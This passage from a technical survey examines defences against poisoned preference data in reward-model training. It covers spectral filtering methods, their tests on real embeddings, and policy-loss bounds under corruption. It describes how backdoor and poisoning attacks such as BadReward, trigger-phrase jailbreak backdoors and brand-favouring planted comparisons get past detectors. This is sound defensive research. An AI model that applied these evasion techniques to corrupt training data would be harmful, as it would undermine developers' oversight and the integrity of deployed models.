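| Filter, corrected threshold | 0.20 s | 0.08 s |
| Entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 0.71 s | 0.35 s |
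| Lai, Rao and Vempala's method | 0.81 s | 0.64 s |
| Projected gradient descent | 82 s | 73 s |
| Semidefinite programming | about 18 min | about 4 min |

The last two methods assign a weight to every data point and search for weights that keep the largest eigenvalue small. Projected gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps. Semidefinite programming solves a sequence of convex problems with constraints on whole matrices, and Anderson and Phillips used a commercial solver for these. Neither method was clearly more accurate than the corrected filter in this test. Entropy scoring has slower rounds, and because the attack was simple, it had little chance to make up the time by needing fewer of them.

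The running example has 1,600 times as many numbers as the larger test. On the same laptop, the filter would take about five and a half minutes if its time grows in proportion to nd, and about 45 minutes if it grows in proportion to nd². A program that uses power iteration should be faster than either figure. Projected gradient descent would take about 37 hours if its time grows in proportion to nd. Semidefinite programming took about 4.4 times as long on 500 points as on 200. At that rate of growth, 100,000 points would take more than two months, even if the dimension stayed at 500.

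### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues designed RandEigen to average gradients in any standard training of neural networks. They tested it mainly in federated learning, in which many participants train a model on their own data and send gradients to a central server for averaging. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Multiply the data by a random matrix to shorten each vector from d to k = log(d)/0.01 coordinates. In the running example, k is about 830.
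2. Find the top eigenvector and eigenvalue of the shortened data's covariance by power iteration.
3. Stop if the eigenvalue has changed by less than one part in 100,000 since the previous round, or if fewer than (1 − 5ε)n points remain.
4. Otherwise delete each point at random, with probability proportional to the size of its projection on the eigenvector, and return to step 2. Stop after 2εn rounds at most.

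The output is the average of the surviving points in their original coordinates. Other filters need to know the variance, and step 3 removes that need. Deleting influential corrupted points lowers the top eigenvalue, and once they are gone, further deletions should change it very little. The running time is nearly proportional to nd.

In reported timings, RandEigen was about 15 times faster than earlier filtering at d = 1,000 and more than 300 times faster above d = 8,000. In tests that trained image classifiers with about 260,000 parameters across 100 participants, it took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per averaging step, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for two earlier methods.

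These speed-ups are relative to implementations that compute full eigendecompositions, which the training experiments do on blocks of 1,000 coordinates. Most of that work is unnecessary because a filter uses only the top eigenvector, which power iteration on the original data would also find. The covariance of 100 gradients has at most 99 nonzero eigenvalues, and the 100-by-100 matrix of inner products between the gradients gives all of them exactly. Computing them this way for 260,000 parameters takes about five billion operations. Dong and colleagues proved a near-linear running time for a strong method six years before Lee and colleagues described RandEigen as the first to have one.

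At the size of the running example, shortening the vectors isn't worthwhile. It takes 680 billion operations, as many as eight rounds of power iteration on the original data, and makes subtle attacks harder to detect. Reducing whitened data from 4,096 dimensions to 830 raises the clean variance to 4.9 on average and to about 10 in some directions, purely by chance. Because an attack must stand out against this larger variance, the least added variance that shows up in the top eigenvalue rises from 0.20 to √(d/k) = 2.2, by the same random-matrix formula as before with k in place of n. The largest hidden shift then grows from about 0.045 to 0.15. Dong and colleagues also use random projection but largely avoid this loss, because they apply the covariance in the original space and use the random vectors only to estimate scores.

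RandEigen also deletes many clean points in the running example. The first round would remove all the planted copies and about 3% of the clean points. Once the copies are gone, the most extreme clean point sets the scale for the deletion probabilities, so a second round would remove about 18% of the rest. The algorithm would then stop because fewer than 95% of the points remain. These deletions are nearly symmetric and raise the sampling error only from 0.20 to about 0.23.

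The proof assumes that ε is below 1/12 and that the clean data is stable when up to a fraction 5ε of it is missing. It also assumes that the adversary can't predict the algorithm's random choices. The resulting bound on the expected bias is

√20 · (2/ε + 2)

times the largest standard deviation of the clean data. This doesn't depend on d, but it grows as ε falls and is about 900 at ε = 1%. The planted copies shift an undefended average by 0.64, so the bound gives no useful assurance here. The case for RandEigen rests on its experiments, in which it stopped nearly all the effect of the attacks tested and cost at most 2% in accuracy when there was no attack.

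RandEigen limits how far an adversary can bias each average, but Lee and colleagues note that some attacks may succeed without biasing any single step by much. They leave such attacks to future work. An adversary who only wants a reward model to favor one brand needs a small shift in one direction, and might succeed in this way.

### Data that does not fit in memory

*Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) reduces memory instead of time. Its algorithm reads each data point once and discards it, using memory nearly proportional to d. Earlier methods kept the whole data set, which means storing at least d² numbers when n is at least d.

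The algorithm stores its filters instead of the surviving points. A filter consists of a direction and a rule for down-weighting points along it, so it takes about d numbers to store. Storing the filters from up to d rounds would take about d² memory, so the algorithm needs a method whose number of rounds is only a power of log d. Because the algorithm can't go back to earlier points, each round draws new points from the stream, passes them through all the existing filters and uses the surviving points to build the next filter.

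The same approach works for logistic regression with whitened, normally distributed features and a θ of bounded length. It recovers θ with an error of order √ε, but it needs about d²/ε comparisons (1.7 billion in the running example), ignoring logarithmic factors. The usual requirement for this error rate is about d/ε (410,000). The adversary is also weaker here, because it chooses how to distort the distribution before anyone draws a sample.

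Memory of order d² is not a real problem for last-layer features. At 4,096 dimensions, d² numbers take up only 67 MB, while the 26 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2 would fill about 430 GB. A computer can read the pairs from disk in small batches and add up the covariance in a single pass, keeping little more than the matrix in memory. Each further round takes another pass to score and delete points.

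### Filtering the gradients of a whole model

Filtering gradients takes much more time and memory when the developer trains the backbone along with the head. With a frozen backbone, the gradient of a comparison is its stored feature difference times a single number, so filtering requires no new passes through the network. If the developer trains all of an eight-billion-parameter model, the gradient of each comparison has eight billion coordinates and takes up 32 GB, twenty times as much memory as the entire running example. Gradients for all 100,000 comparisons would fill 3,200 TB.

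If the developer recomputes the gradients at each step of power iteration, each step takes at least about as many operations as a full training pass over the data, or 4.8 × 10¹⁸ at six per parameter per token. Fifty steps would take 150 times as much computation as embedding the responses. Shortening each gradient by random projection, as in RandEigen, requires only one pass. Projecting to about 2,300 coordinates adds roughly three-quarters to the computation needed for each gradient.

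Some practical implementations save time and memory by cutting each gradient into blocks of about 1,000 coordinates and filtering each block separately. Choudhary and colleagues prove that this brings back a bias that grows with the dimension. An adversary can shift the average in each block by about √ε without raising that block's variance above the filter's threshold. The blocks are orthogonal, so the squared shifts add up, and c blocks give a total shift of about √(εc). With blocks of fixed size, this is of order √(εd), as bad as taking the median of each coordinate. An eight-billion-parameter model has about eight million such blocks, so the total shift can be about 2,800 times the shift in one block.

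Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the direction of greatest variance takes about n²d or d³ operations, and so argue that the computational bottleneck is fundamental. That estimate is too high for a filter, which can use any direction with nearly the greatest variance, such as one provided by power iteration or entropy scoring. Splitting last-layer features into blocks is also unnecessary. Dividing 4,096 features into four blocks could double the bias and would save only a few seconds of computation.

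A developer who fine-tunes the backbone could filter the last-layer features instead of the full gradients. The features change as the backbone learns, so the developer would have to recompute them periodically. Recomputing them once per pass over the training data adds about a third to the training compute. The guarantees for fixed features no longer apply in this setting.

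## Tests on real embeddings and how failure shows

Most of the simulations so far used normally distributed data. Anderson and Phillips also tested robust averages on embeddings from real models, whose covariance is unknown and uneven. The filter failed badly on these embeddings, even with the corrected threshold. Entropy scoring, which scores points along many directions at once, worked well only with an extra stopping rule.

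### Averaging two meanings of one word

Anderson and Phillips had ChatGPT-4o write 400 sentences that use "field" for a piece of land and 400 that use it for a branch of study. They ran the sentences through four small language models and kept the last layer's vector for the word "field". The vectors have 384 dimensions in MiniLM, 512 in T5 and 768 in BERT and ALBERT. For the filter and entropy scoring, they divided all the vectors by the same number so that the average variance per coordinate was 1.

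The first test used only the land sentences. Each method estimated the mean from all the vectors but one, and the error was the distance from that estimate to the vector left out. The test averaged the smallest 90% of these errors. No method clearly beat the plain average, as one would expect on clean data. Entropy scoring nearly matched it, but the filter did much worse on all four models.

In the second test, up to 45% of the 400 vectors came from the study sentences, and the target was the mean of the land vectors. On every model, entropy scoring was almost as accurate as averaging only the land vectors in the sample. The filter again failed badly, with errors well above those of the plain average except when corruption was heavy.

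Two simpler methods did better than the filter. Median of means splits the data into ten groups, averages each group and takes the coordinate-wise median of the ten averages. It always beat the plain average in these tests. Deleting the points furthest from a rough first estimate did nearly as well as entropy scoring on three of the models. This deletion method was less reliable on MiniLM, particularly when Anderson and Phillips swapped the roles of the two meanings.

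The filter probably failed because dividing all the data by one number doesn't whiten it. With 400 vectors in 768 dimensions, the corrected threshold is 8.3, so the filter keeps deleting vectors until no direction has more than about 1.1% of the original total variance. In the larger models that Chakraborty and colleagues measured, one coordinate held about 9% of the total variance on average. If one coordinate held that share in BERT, clean vectors would have a top eigenvalue of about 69. The same share and scaling would give clean data in the running example a top eigenvalue of about 370, where the threshold is 1.52.

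### Stopping after removing 2ε of the data

Entropy scoring uses the same threshold, so on uneven data it would also keep deleting clean points. Anderson and Phillips therefore stop it once it has removed more than 2ε of the data, even if the eigenvalue is still above the threshold. In their tests on MiniLM and BERT, entropy scoring without this rule did significantly worse than the plain average on clean embeddings and lost its accuracy on corrupted ones.

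The rule helped the filter only slightly. The filter deletes every point beyond its cutoff at once, so a single round may remove far more than 2ε before the rule applies. This is at most part of the explanation, because Anderson and Phillips also tried a filter that deletes a fraction ε/2 per round, as entropy scoring does. That filter did well on clean embeddings but still had larger errors than the plain average on most corrupted ones. The direction of greatest variance in real embeddings may reflect ordinary differences between sentences, in which case scoring along it alone finds the wrong points.

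The rule requires a value for ε, and the embedding tests used its true value. In synthetic tests with 20% corruption, entropy scoring with the rule became less accurate when the assumed ε was too low.

With an assumed ε of 1%, entropy scoring in the running example would delete about 500 comparisons per round and stop soon after the total reached 2,000. If the features were badly whitened, it would delete that many even from clean data. The stopping rule limits the harm from a wrong threshold, but the number of deletions then can't be used to estimate how many comparisons are corrupted.

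### Images and word vectors

Anderson and Phillips repeated the tests on cat photographs corrupted with dog photographs, using four image models. They also tested pleasant words corrupted with unpleasant ones, using GloVe, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context.

| Data | Vectors | Dimensions | Filter, corrected threshold | Entropy scoring, with stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
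| Two meanings of "field" | 400 | 384 to 768 | Usually far worse than the plain average | Nearly matched the clean average |
| Cats and dogs | 1,000 | 512 to 2,048 | Far worse than the plain average | Nearly matched the clean average |
| Pleasant and unpleasant words | 100 | 50 to 300 | Matched the plain average | Beat the plain average at 200 and 300 dimensions, but fell short of the clean average |

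The filter still failed in image tests with 5,000 vectors in 512 dimensions and 10% corruption, so a shortage of data isn't the only cause of its failure. Only entropy scoring and median of means consistently beat the plain average in these tests.

### How far these tests are from a reward model

These experiments estimate an average and don't fit a reward. They contain no comparisons or preference labels, and each vector represents one word or image instead of the difference between two responses. The corruption comes from another natural category, so nobody designed it to get past the filter. The largest language-model dimension, 768, is less than a fifth of the running example's 4,096. The tests are harder than the running example in one respect, because they have less data per dimension. The running example has 24 comparisons per dimension, while the "field" tests have about one vector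 per dimension or fewer, and even the largest image test has fewer than ten.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) comes closer to reward modeling. It trains a reward that is linear in BERT features on HelpSteer, a data set of human ratings, and considers an attacker who adapts as the data arrives. But it fits scores for single responses with a hinge loss instead of fitting comparisons with logistic regression, and it aims to certify how robust the training is rather than to test a filter.

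### When corrupted data has shaped the features

So far the adversary could corrupt the comparisons but not the backbone that turns text into features. If a developer fine-tunes the backbone on the same comparisons, the corruption also changes the features. This can make planted data easier to detect, as *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) showed for image classifiers.

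In a backdoor attack, an adversary adds a small mark to some training images and labels them as a chosen class. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns marked images to that class. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 250 planted images were enough to make the network misclassify about 90% of marked test images. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%, so a standard test would not reveal the attack.

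Their defence works as follows:

1. Train the network on all the data, including the planted images.
2. For each class, collect the network's features and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction of greatest variance, and score each image by its squared projection on it.
4. Delete the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of planted ones.
5. Retrain the network from scratch.

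This is one round of the filter, applied to learned features. It didn't work on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between images hid the planted ones. During training, the network learns to represent the mark strongly because the mark alone predicts the label. In two experiments, the planted images raised the largest singular value of the centred features by 35% and 85%, but the second-largest by only 8% and 16%. After the filter removed suspect images and the network was retrained, its error rate on marked images was within one percentage point of a cleanly trained network's.

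Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if their means are at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart. At ε = 1% that is 24.5 standard deviations, which shifts the overall average by 0.24 standard deviations, and the guarantee doesn't cover weaker attacks.

The same process could occur in a reward model. If responses containing a certain phrase always win, fine-tuning pushes the backbone to represent that phrase strongly. Flipped labels can't change fixed features, but fine-tuning might make them detectable if the flipped comparisons share such a phrase. A frozen general-purpose backbone isn't trained on these comparisons, so they can't strengthen its representation of the phrase. The success of spectral signatures is therefore weaker evidence that filtering would work on a frozen backbone's features.

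Fine-tuning the backbone on corrupted data also makes the damage harder to repair. Suppose the developer deletes the planted comparisons and refits only θ. If the backbone represents the phrase along a separate direction, honest comparisons vary little along it, and a quadratic penalty will keep the weight on that direction near zero. But if the backbone has learned to represent the phrase as good writing, the refitted reward will still favour it. The developer would then have to retrain the backbone from a version that predates the corrupted comparisons.

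Later attacks did not leave a strong signature. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the defence on 800 images, including 100 planted ones whose features were close to those of the class they imitated. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images the defence flagged was planted. A random selection of 135 would include about 17 planted images, so the planted images must have been less extreme than ordinary ones along the direction the defence used.

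Hayase, Kong, Somani and Oh introduced SPECTRE in 2021 to strengthen the signature. It uses a robust estimate of the covariance so that ordinary variation hides less of the planted data, which is also why whitening helps the filter. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against an attack on methods that compress a training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated planted from clean samples on the image data set SVHN but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third data set, STL10, never exceeded 50%.

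### Detection in language models and reward models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply similar methods to language. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies models of program code, where every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) looks for poisoned examples in a language model's prompt. It embeds each example with MiniLM, rescales every coordinate to variance 1 and examines the main directions of variance. This rescaling leaves the correlations between coordinates, so it does not fully whiten the embeddings. MiniLM is also a different model from the one under attack, and may not represent the feature that the attack exploits.

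*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines reward models trained on poisoned data. In the extreme case, adding one meaningless token reverses which response the model prefers. The paper finds the unstable features much more reliably by using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features. *SAFER* (2025) uses a similar decomposition to find individual preference annotations that are problematic or highly influential. Both methods could help a developer understand what a suspicious direction represents, which an eigenvector alone doesn't show.

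*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed detection figures. It studies text-to-image reward models that put a small trained network on top of a frozen image encoder. In its attack, BadReward, honest annotators supply the labels. The adversary slightly changes the pixels of a good image so that its features resemble those of an image containing a target concept, such as baldness for prompts about a CEO. The adversary then submits the altered image alongside a worse one. In a small blind study, annotators preferred the altered image in 92% of pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as anomalous.

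With 2% of the comparisons poisoned, the reward models preferred images containing the target concept in 88% to 100% of test pairs. Before the attack, they did so in 8% to 56%.

Duan and colleagues then tried six detectors for the poisoned pairs. The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The last two columns give the share of poisoned pairs found when the detector flags 1% or 5% of clean pairs.

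| Score | AUROC | Found at 1% | Found at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reward for the chosen image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Low reward gap between the two images | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, chosen image | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, feature difference | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation forest, chosen image | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Isolation forest, feature difference | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |

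The first two rows use scores from a reward model trained on clean data, which a developer may not have. In the running example, filtering by these scores would at best delete 4,950 honest comparisons to catch 86 of the 1,000 corrupted ones. The best figure in the table, 0.808, may be too favourable, because the poisoned and clean images came from different generators and the detector may have picked up that difference.

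None of the six detectors is a spectral filter. Duan and colleagues left out spectral signatures and robust covariance methods because these assume that the poison is mislabelled. That reason doesn't apply to a filter on the feature differences x, which doesn't use labels. Mahalanobis distance measures length after whitening, so it misses planted clusters of points whose whitened length is ordinary. The results therefore confirm that checking points one at a time is a weak defence, but they don't show whether a filter would detect that many poisoned pairs point the same way.

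*Best-of-Venom* (2024) reported similarly poor results for text. Detecting poisoned data was ineffective against planted preferences, though training the reward model and the language model on separate data reduced the attack's effect. However, Lee and colleagues plotted gradients from four published poisoning attacks, one of them on a language model, and found that the poisoned gradients stood out clearly from clean ones. A filter may therefore stop attacks that weren't designed to avoid detection but miss those that imitate honest data.

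### Deleting honest minorities

A filter can't tell a planted cluster from a small group of honest people with unusual preferences, because both add variance along one direction.

Anderson and Phillips' test with three clean clusters shows how much honest data this could affect. In 500 dimensions, neighbouring clusters are about 22 standard deviations apart. After scaling, the largest eigenvalue of the clean data is about 200, and the threshold for 500 points is 6.0, so the filter can't stop until only one cluster is left. Because the true mean lies in the middle cluster, the filter could delete two-thirds of the honest data and still return an accurate average, and their error measure would not detect the loss.

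In the running example, suppose 500 comparisons come from annotators with a specialist interest that the trusted pairs used for whitening don't cover. Suppose also that the vectors yx for these comparisons share a component of about 8.6 standard deviations, which would account for less than 2% of a typical vector's squared length. This component adds enough variance to trigger the filter, which would delete these comparisons first because they lie further out along that direction than the others.

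Stopping after removing a 2ε fraction of the data limits the loss to about 2,000 comparisons, but all of the comparisons from an honest group smaller than that could still be removed. If this lowered the reward's accuracy on the 500 specialist comparisons from 67% to 33%, its accuracy over all comparisons would fall by only 0.17 percentage points.

Whitening and filtering each topic separately would protect small groups but weaken the defence. For a topic with 500 comparisons in 4,096 dimensions, the corrected threshold is 18.6 instead of 1.52, so an adversary who targets that topic could corrupt its data much more without triggering the filter.

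Information from outside the features is more useful. A developer can read a sample of the deleted comparisons and check who submitted them. Hundreds of near-identical pairs from one new account suggest an attack, while varied pairs from many established annotators suggest a genuine group. Having other people relabel the deleted pairs can expose flipped labels, but it wouldn't expose an attack like BadReward, where honest annotators agree with the planted preference.

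### Checking a filtered fit

A developer can look for these failures with trusted response pairs for measuring the covariance and a separate trusted set of comparisons with reliable labels. The figures below are calculated for the running example, assuming accurately whitened features.

1. **Plot the eigenvalues before and after filtering.** Clean data should give values between about 0.64 and 1.45. A few eigenvalues far above that range suggest planted clusters or small honest groups, while hundreds above it suggest that the whitening is wrong. After filtering, none should exceed 1.52.

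2. **Count the deletions.** The theory predicts fewer than 1,500, made up of 1,000 corrupted comparisons and fewer than 500 honest ones. If the method stops only because it has reached 2ε, or 2,000 deletions, either ε is too low or the filter is deleting honest data. Running it on trusted pairs that played no part in the whitening helps to tell which, because it should delete almost none of them.

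3. **Inject known corruption into a copy of the data.** Adding 1,000 vectors that share a component of 10 standard deviations raises the variance along that direction by about 1, and the filter should find them. Adding 100 raises it by only 0.1, and they should get through. The developer should also write planted responses as text and run them through the backbone, since real text may not produce the intended vectors. Injecting trusted comparisons on a rare topic tests the opposite error, whether the filter deletes an honest group.

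4. **Compare accuracy by subgroup on the trusted comparisons.** The developer should fit the reward to all the data, to the filtered data and to data with the same number of comparisons deleted at random. If one topic loses accuracy only in the filtered fit, the filter has probably deleted honest comparisons about it. With 400 comparisons in a subgroup, an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so small groups need more trusted data than a random sample would supply.

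5. **Repeat the filtering with different values of ε**, such as 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The number of deletions should level off once the assumed ε exceeds the true one. If it keeps rising in proportion to ε, the stopping rule is ending the process instead of the threshold, and the extra deletions are probably honest comparisons.

The subgroups in the fourth check should include possible attack targets, such as brand names and political topics, because overall scores can hide a successful attack. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), poisoning 0.5% of the data cut a reward model's accuracy to about 40% on prompts containing the adversary's trigger, yet the attack was hard to detect with conventional evaluation. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found the same problem in models trained directly on preferences. When 10% of the pairs favoured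 responses hostile to AI, the models gave such responses more often on new prompts, but their score on the general benchmark still improved.

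## From an error in the reward to an error in the policy

The checks described so far test a reward on responses that people have compared. A policy trained on that reward generates its own responses, and training pushes it towards those that score highest. A reward that is accurate on average can still produce a bad policy if its errors are large on responses the policy can generate.

### How optimisation finds the errors

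Let e = θ̂ − θ be the error in the fitted parameter. A response with features φ then gets a score that is wrong by e·φ. Choosing the response with the highest score favours responses with a high true reward, but also responses whose features point along e.

In the running example, sampling error and the bias left after filtering give e a whitened length of about 0.49. If the policy chooses among responses that vary in the same way as the data, about a fifth of the chosen response's apparent advantage is error. That share doesn't depend on how many responses the policy chooses from, so harder optimisation still raises the true reward, at about four-fifths of the apparent rate.

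This limit on the reward error does not hold outside the data. In a direction where feature differences have variance 0.0002, a whitened bias of 0.2 is an error of 14 in the raw weight. If a response moves by 0.1 in that direction, about seven standard deviations, its score is wrong by 1.4, while true rewards typically differ by about 1. No uncorrupted comparison contains a shift that large, but a policy can reach it through many small updates.

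An adversary benefits from the same effect. The invented brokerage rarely appears in honest comparisons, but a policy can praise it in every answer.

### Coverage and the pessimistic policy

Zhu and colleagues analyse this problem for clean data. They define a policy's loss as how far its average true reward falls below that of the best policy. The greedy policy picks the response with the highest θ̂·φ for each prompt. They construct a case with only four possible responses in which the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every sample size above one.

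More data can fail to help. Suppose a poor response appears in only one comparison and wins it by luck, which happens 27% of the time if its true reward is one unit below the other response's. The fitted reward model gives it a high score, and the greedy policy chooses it. Adding comparisons between other responses doesn't correct the mistake.

The remedy is to judge each policy by the worst reward that is consistent with the data:

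1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Collect every parameter within a whitened distance f of θ̂, with f large enough that the true θ is very likely among them.
3. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any of these parameters gives it, relative to a fixed reference.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

This is called pessimism. For linear rewards, step 3 has a formula. If m is the average of the policy's features minus the reference features, the lowest value is

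θ̂·m − f·√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m).

The square root is the length of m after whitening. It is large when the policy moves in directions where the data varies little, so such policies get a large penalty. For the target policy, which is the one we hope to match, this length measures coverage, and a small value means the data covers the target well.

The penalty uses a reference vector because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If the only two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first coordinate. Without a reference, that uncertainty could make the penalty enormous. Subtracting (1, 0) from both feature vectors sets their first coordinates to zero, so the unknown weight no longer affects the penalty.

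The true θ is in the set, so the chosen policy's true value is at least its lowest value over the set. The algorithm chose the policy whose lowest value is highest, so that value is at least the target's lowest value. The target's lowest value is at most 2f·√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m) below its true value, so the chosen policy's true value is at most that far below the target's. Only the target needs good coverage. On clean data f is of order √(d/n) when reward differences are bounded, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order.

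The guarantee is weak in the running example even without an adversary. A target that moves a whitened distance of 1 along θ gains 1 in reward. With f = 0.45, the pessimistic policy may lose up to 0.9 of that gain. With the bias left after filtering, f rises to 0.49 and the bound guarantees only 2% of the gain. Moving the same distance along θ̂ would keep about 90% of the gain. In the worst case, all the error points in the most harmful direction, but most sampling error is unrelated to the target.

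Planted comparisons can also defeat the penalty. The cluster attack makes its own direction look well covered, which shrinks the penalty there by a factor of 6.5. The developer should therefore compute Σ from trusted pairs, or at least from filtered data.

The exact method is impractical when the policy is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues point out that InstructGPT's training penalises the policy for moving away from the original model, and they see their analysis as a justification for such penalties. The penalty works as pessimism only if staying near the original model also keeps the policy near the responses that people compared.

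### Three guarantees for corrupted data

Mandal and colleagues prove three bounds on the policy's loss under full corruption, each with a different coverage assumption. In their setting, features have length at most 1 and θ has length at most √d, which is 64 here, so no policy can lose more than 128 on a single response.

**Uniform coverage**, the condition in the earlier theorem on θ̂, requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ to be at least ξL, where L is the greatest length of a response's feature vector. Then θ̂ is close to θ in Euclidean distance, so the method needs no pessimism. The loss is at most of order √d times the earlier bound on that distance. As ε shrinks, the exponential factor in that bound grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε, so the bound on the loss falls almost in proportion to ε.

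The data needs to cover only the feature directions that the target policy uses. The **relative condition number** ρ measures this coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the variance of the feature differences between the target policy and a reference to the variance in the data, and it must be finite. The method builds a set of plausible rewards and searches it for the worst one.

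The **generalised coverage** assumption requires φ̄ᵀΣ₊⁻²φ̄ to be at most some constant ν. Here φ̄ is the target's average features, and Σ₊ is the average of (φ₁ + φ₂)(φ₁ + φ₂)ᵀ over the pairs of responses in the data. The final guarantee also needs a finite ρ.

The table gives the bounds for a single response at d = 4,096 and ε = 1%, with ρ and ν set to 1 and other constants left out.

| Coverage | Order of the loss | Value at ε = 1% | Comparisons needed |
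|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | √d · ε^(1−o(1))/ξ | Condition not met | polynomial in d, divided by ε² |
| Relative condition number | d√ε + d^(3/4) ε^(1/4) | 410 + 162 | d⁵/ε³, about 10²⁴ |
| Generalised | d^(3/2)√ε | 26,000 | d⁴/ε², about 3 × 10¹⁸ |

The first row fails because uniform coverage carries an implicit factor of d. The earlier calculation implies that ξ is at most 4L/d, so with L = 1 the theorem's requirement that ξ ≥ 5ε limits ε to about 0.02%. At that limit, with a 10% chance of failure, the bound is about 2,300. Even with only one corrupted comparison in 100,000, the bound is about 180, which is more than any policy can lose.

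The other two bounds also exceed 128. The third has a better power of ε than the second, but its factor of d^(3/2) makes it larger unless ε is below 1/d³, or one comparison in 69 billion, which is far below any realistic corruption rate. Setting ν to 1 is also optimistic. If the target's average features have length 0.1 and point in a direction with only 1/d of the greatest possible variance, ν is about 10,000.

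A bound larger than the greatest possible loss is called vacuous. It gives the developer no assurance, but it doesn't show that the algorithm would fail, since it is only an upper limit and a better proof might lower it. Experiments could help show how the methods behave, but Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world, where an agent moves between squares. They leave tests on language models to future work.

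### Private and corrupted labels

Much simpler methods are enough when the adversary can change only labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) treats reward learning and direct preference optimisation together. When rewards are linear and policies log-linear, both are logistic regressions on feature differences, so one bound on the error in θ̂ leads to a bound for the policy each method produces.

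They also consider annotators who want to keep their preferences private. A privacy step flips each label at random with probability 1/(1 + e^p), where a smaller p gives more privacy. The developer then applies the correction for a known flip rate described earlier, which multiplies the random variation in the labels by

c = (e^p + 1)/(e^p − 1).

At p = 1, the flip rate is 27% and c is about 2.2.

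The order of events matters. If the adversary acts before the privacy step, the random flips weaken the attack and the correction merely restores it to its original strength. If the adversary acts afterwards, the attack arrives at full strength and the correction multiplies it by c. The whitened error of θ̂ is at most of order

K(√ε + c√(d/n)) in the first case, and K(c√ε + c√(d/n)) in the second.

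Here K = 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is the largest possible reward difference. K is 5.1 when R is 1, but about 22,000 when R is 10, because labels carry little information about the size of a large reward difference. If the data covers every direction, the bound on the plain distance between θ̂ and θ has ε/ξ in place of √ε, where ξ is now the smallest eigenvalue of Σ itself.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on a synthetic set of 1,697 financial preferences to test whether it matters if labels are corrupted before or after the privacy step. Corruption after the privacy step did more damage, and the gap grew with stronger privacy. Part of this gap comes from a larger number of wrong labels, because their corruption always set the selected labels to the wrong answer, and a later privacy step could flip some of them back. They also selected the labels to corrupt at random, so the experiment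 didn't test an adversary with a target.

The two kinds of policy need different coverage. A reward model can be combined with pessimism, so the data has to cover only the target policy, and the loss is at most of order √(dρ) times the error in θ̂. Standard direct preference optimisation has no pessimistic step, so its bound uses the largest relative condition number of any policy in the class, which can be much larger. Song and others showed earlier that standard versions of the method can't avoid this kind of dependence.

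For a reward model with ε = 1%, ρ = 1, R = 1 and no privacy, the corruption part of the loss bound is √d · K√ε, or about 33. No policy can lose more than 1 when rewards differ by at most 1, so this bound is vacuous too.

Zhou and colleagues also report that the 2024 version of the uniform-coverage proof by Mandal and colleagues wrongly omitted the factor K. The July 2026 revision contains a similar factor, e^(2L).

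### Several agents with different preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to k agents that act together, such as autonomous vehicles or traders in a market. Each comparison now has k labels, one for each agent's preference, and the adversary may replace whole comparisons.

The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The loss becomes the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change. With uniform coverage, the gap is almost proportional to kε once there is enough data. If the data covers only an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent, the gap is of order k·d^(3/4)√ε. The data must cover these deviations as well as the equilibrium, because otherwise we can't tell whether an agent would gain by deviating.

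Neither algorithm is practical, since both search over all joint policies. Nika and colleagues therefore relax the goal to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate through shared random signals but none gains by committing in advance to a policy of its own. They can compute an approximate equilibrium of this kind with the same √ε dependence in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial.

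At d = 4,096 and ε = 1%, d^(3/4)√ε is about 51 for each agent, far below the 26,000 in the earlier table. But the coverage assumption is stronger than it looks, because with one agent every policy is a deviation by a single agent, so the data has to cover all policies and not just the target.

### Which dependence on d and ε is necessary

When the reward is defined on single responses, several of the powers of d above are artifacts of the proofs. The short calculations below are for that case.

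The uniform-coverage bound has a factor of √d because Mandal and colleagues allow the best achievable reward to change by √d times the distance between θ̂ and θ. When features have length at most 1, moving θ by a distance D changes the reward of any response by at most D. The greedy policy can therefore lose at most 2D, and Zhou and colleagues use this bound.

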